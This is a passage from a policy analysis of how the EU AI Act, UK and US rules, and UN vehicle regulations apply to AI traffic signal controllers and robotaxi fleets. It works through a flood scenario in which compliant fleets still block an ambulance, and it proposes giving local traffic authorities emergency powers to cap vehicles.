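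A city could meet the purpose of the oversight rule for traffic signals by setting limits in advance and giving operators a way to return a junction to fixed timing. It would also need to test that fallback, since fixed timing designed for ordinary traffic may work badly during a closure.

The Act is less clear about which signal software it covers. Its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A shield that blocks conflicting green lights fits this description. A learned controller that sets the length of each green light may not fit, even though its decisions could trap an ambulance in a queue, because the signals need the controller to function.

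The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to software in cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. A signal controller and a robotaxi at the same junction may therefore have to meet different requirements for logs and human oversight.

Several of these regimes are not yet fully in force.

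| Rules | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's emergency duties for robotaxi companies | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024, with the full authorisation scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 |
| UN rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems | In force since January 2021 |
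| UN rules for fully automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, but a six-month period for objections has to pass first |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk traffic control | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

### When everyone follows the rules and the network fails

Suppose a flood closes a bridge, and three robotaxi fleets and several navigation apps send traffic to the same avenue. The traffic signals give the avenue longer green lights, as their designers intended. Every robotaxi obeys the law and stays within its company's permit. The avenue jams anyway, and an ambulance is stuck there for 40 minutes.

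None of these regimes clearly makes one body responsible for the whole failure. NHTSA would probably find no defect in any vehicle. The California DMV can reduce how many cars a company runs in an area, but it does not control the signals or the apps. The city controls the signals but not fleet size. Under the EU AI Act, suppliers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a jam that clears in three hours may not count unless someone dies or suffers serious harm.

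England comes closest to an answer because the Traffic Management Act 2004 gives each local traffic authority a duty to keep traffic moving on its road network, as far as is reasonably practicable. However, the authority cannot tell a fleet or an app which route to choose. The new inspectors could investigate if the incident involved an authorised automated vehicle, but they would not assign blame.

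Courts may find it hard to assign responsibility afterwards. Suppose the avenue has room for 200 vehicles and 300 arrive, including 40 from each of the three fleets. If any one fleet had been absent, 260 vehicles would still have arrived and the avenue would still have jammed. A legal test based on whether the harm would have happened without a particular company's cars would therefore clear all three companies. Yet if all three fleets had been absent, only 180 vehicles would have arrived and the ambulance could have got through.

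It would be better to assign the duty in advance. The local traffic authority is the natural choice because it already runs the signals and deals with every road user. It would need live data from fleets and navigation companies, and the power to limit how many vehicles they send into a district during an emergency. In the example, a temporary limit of six cars per fleet would cut the total to 198. But the authority might blame the fleets for a jam that its own signals caused, so an independent body should investigate serious failures and hear companies' appeals against the limits.
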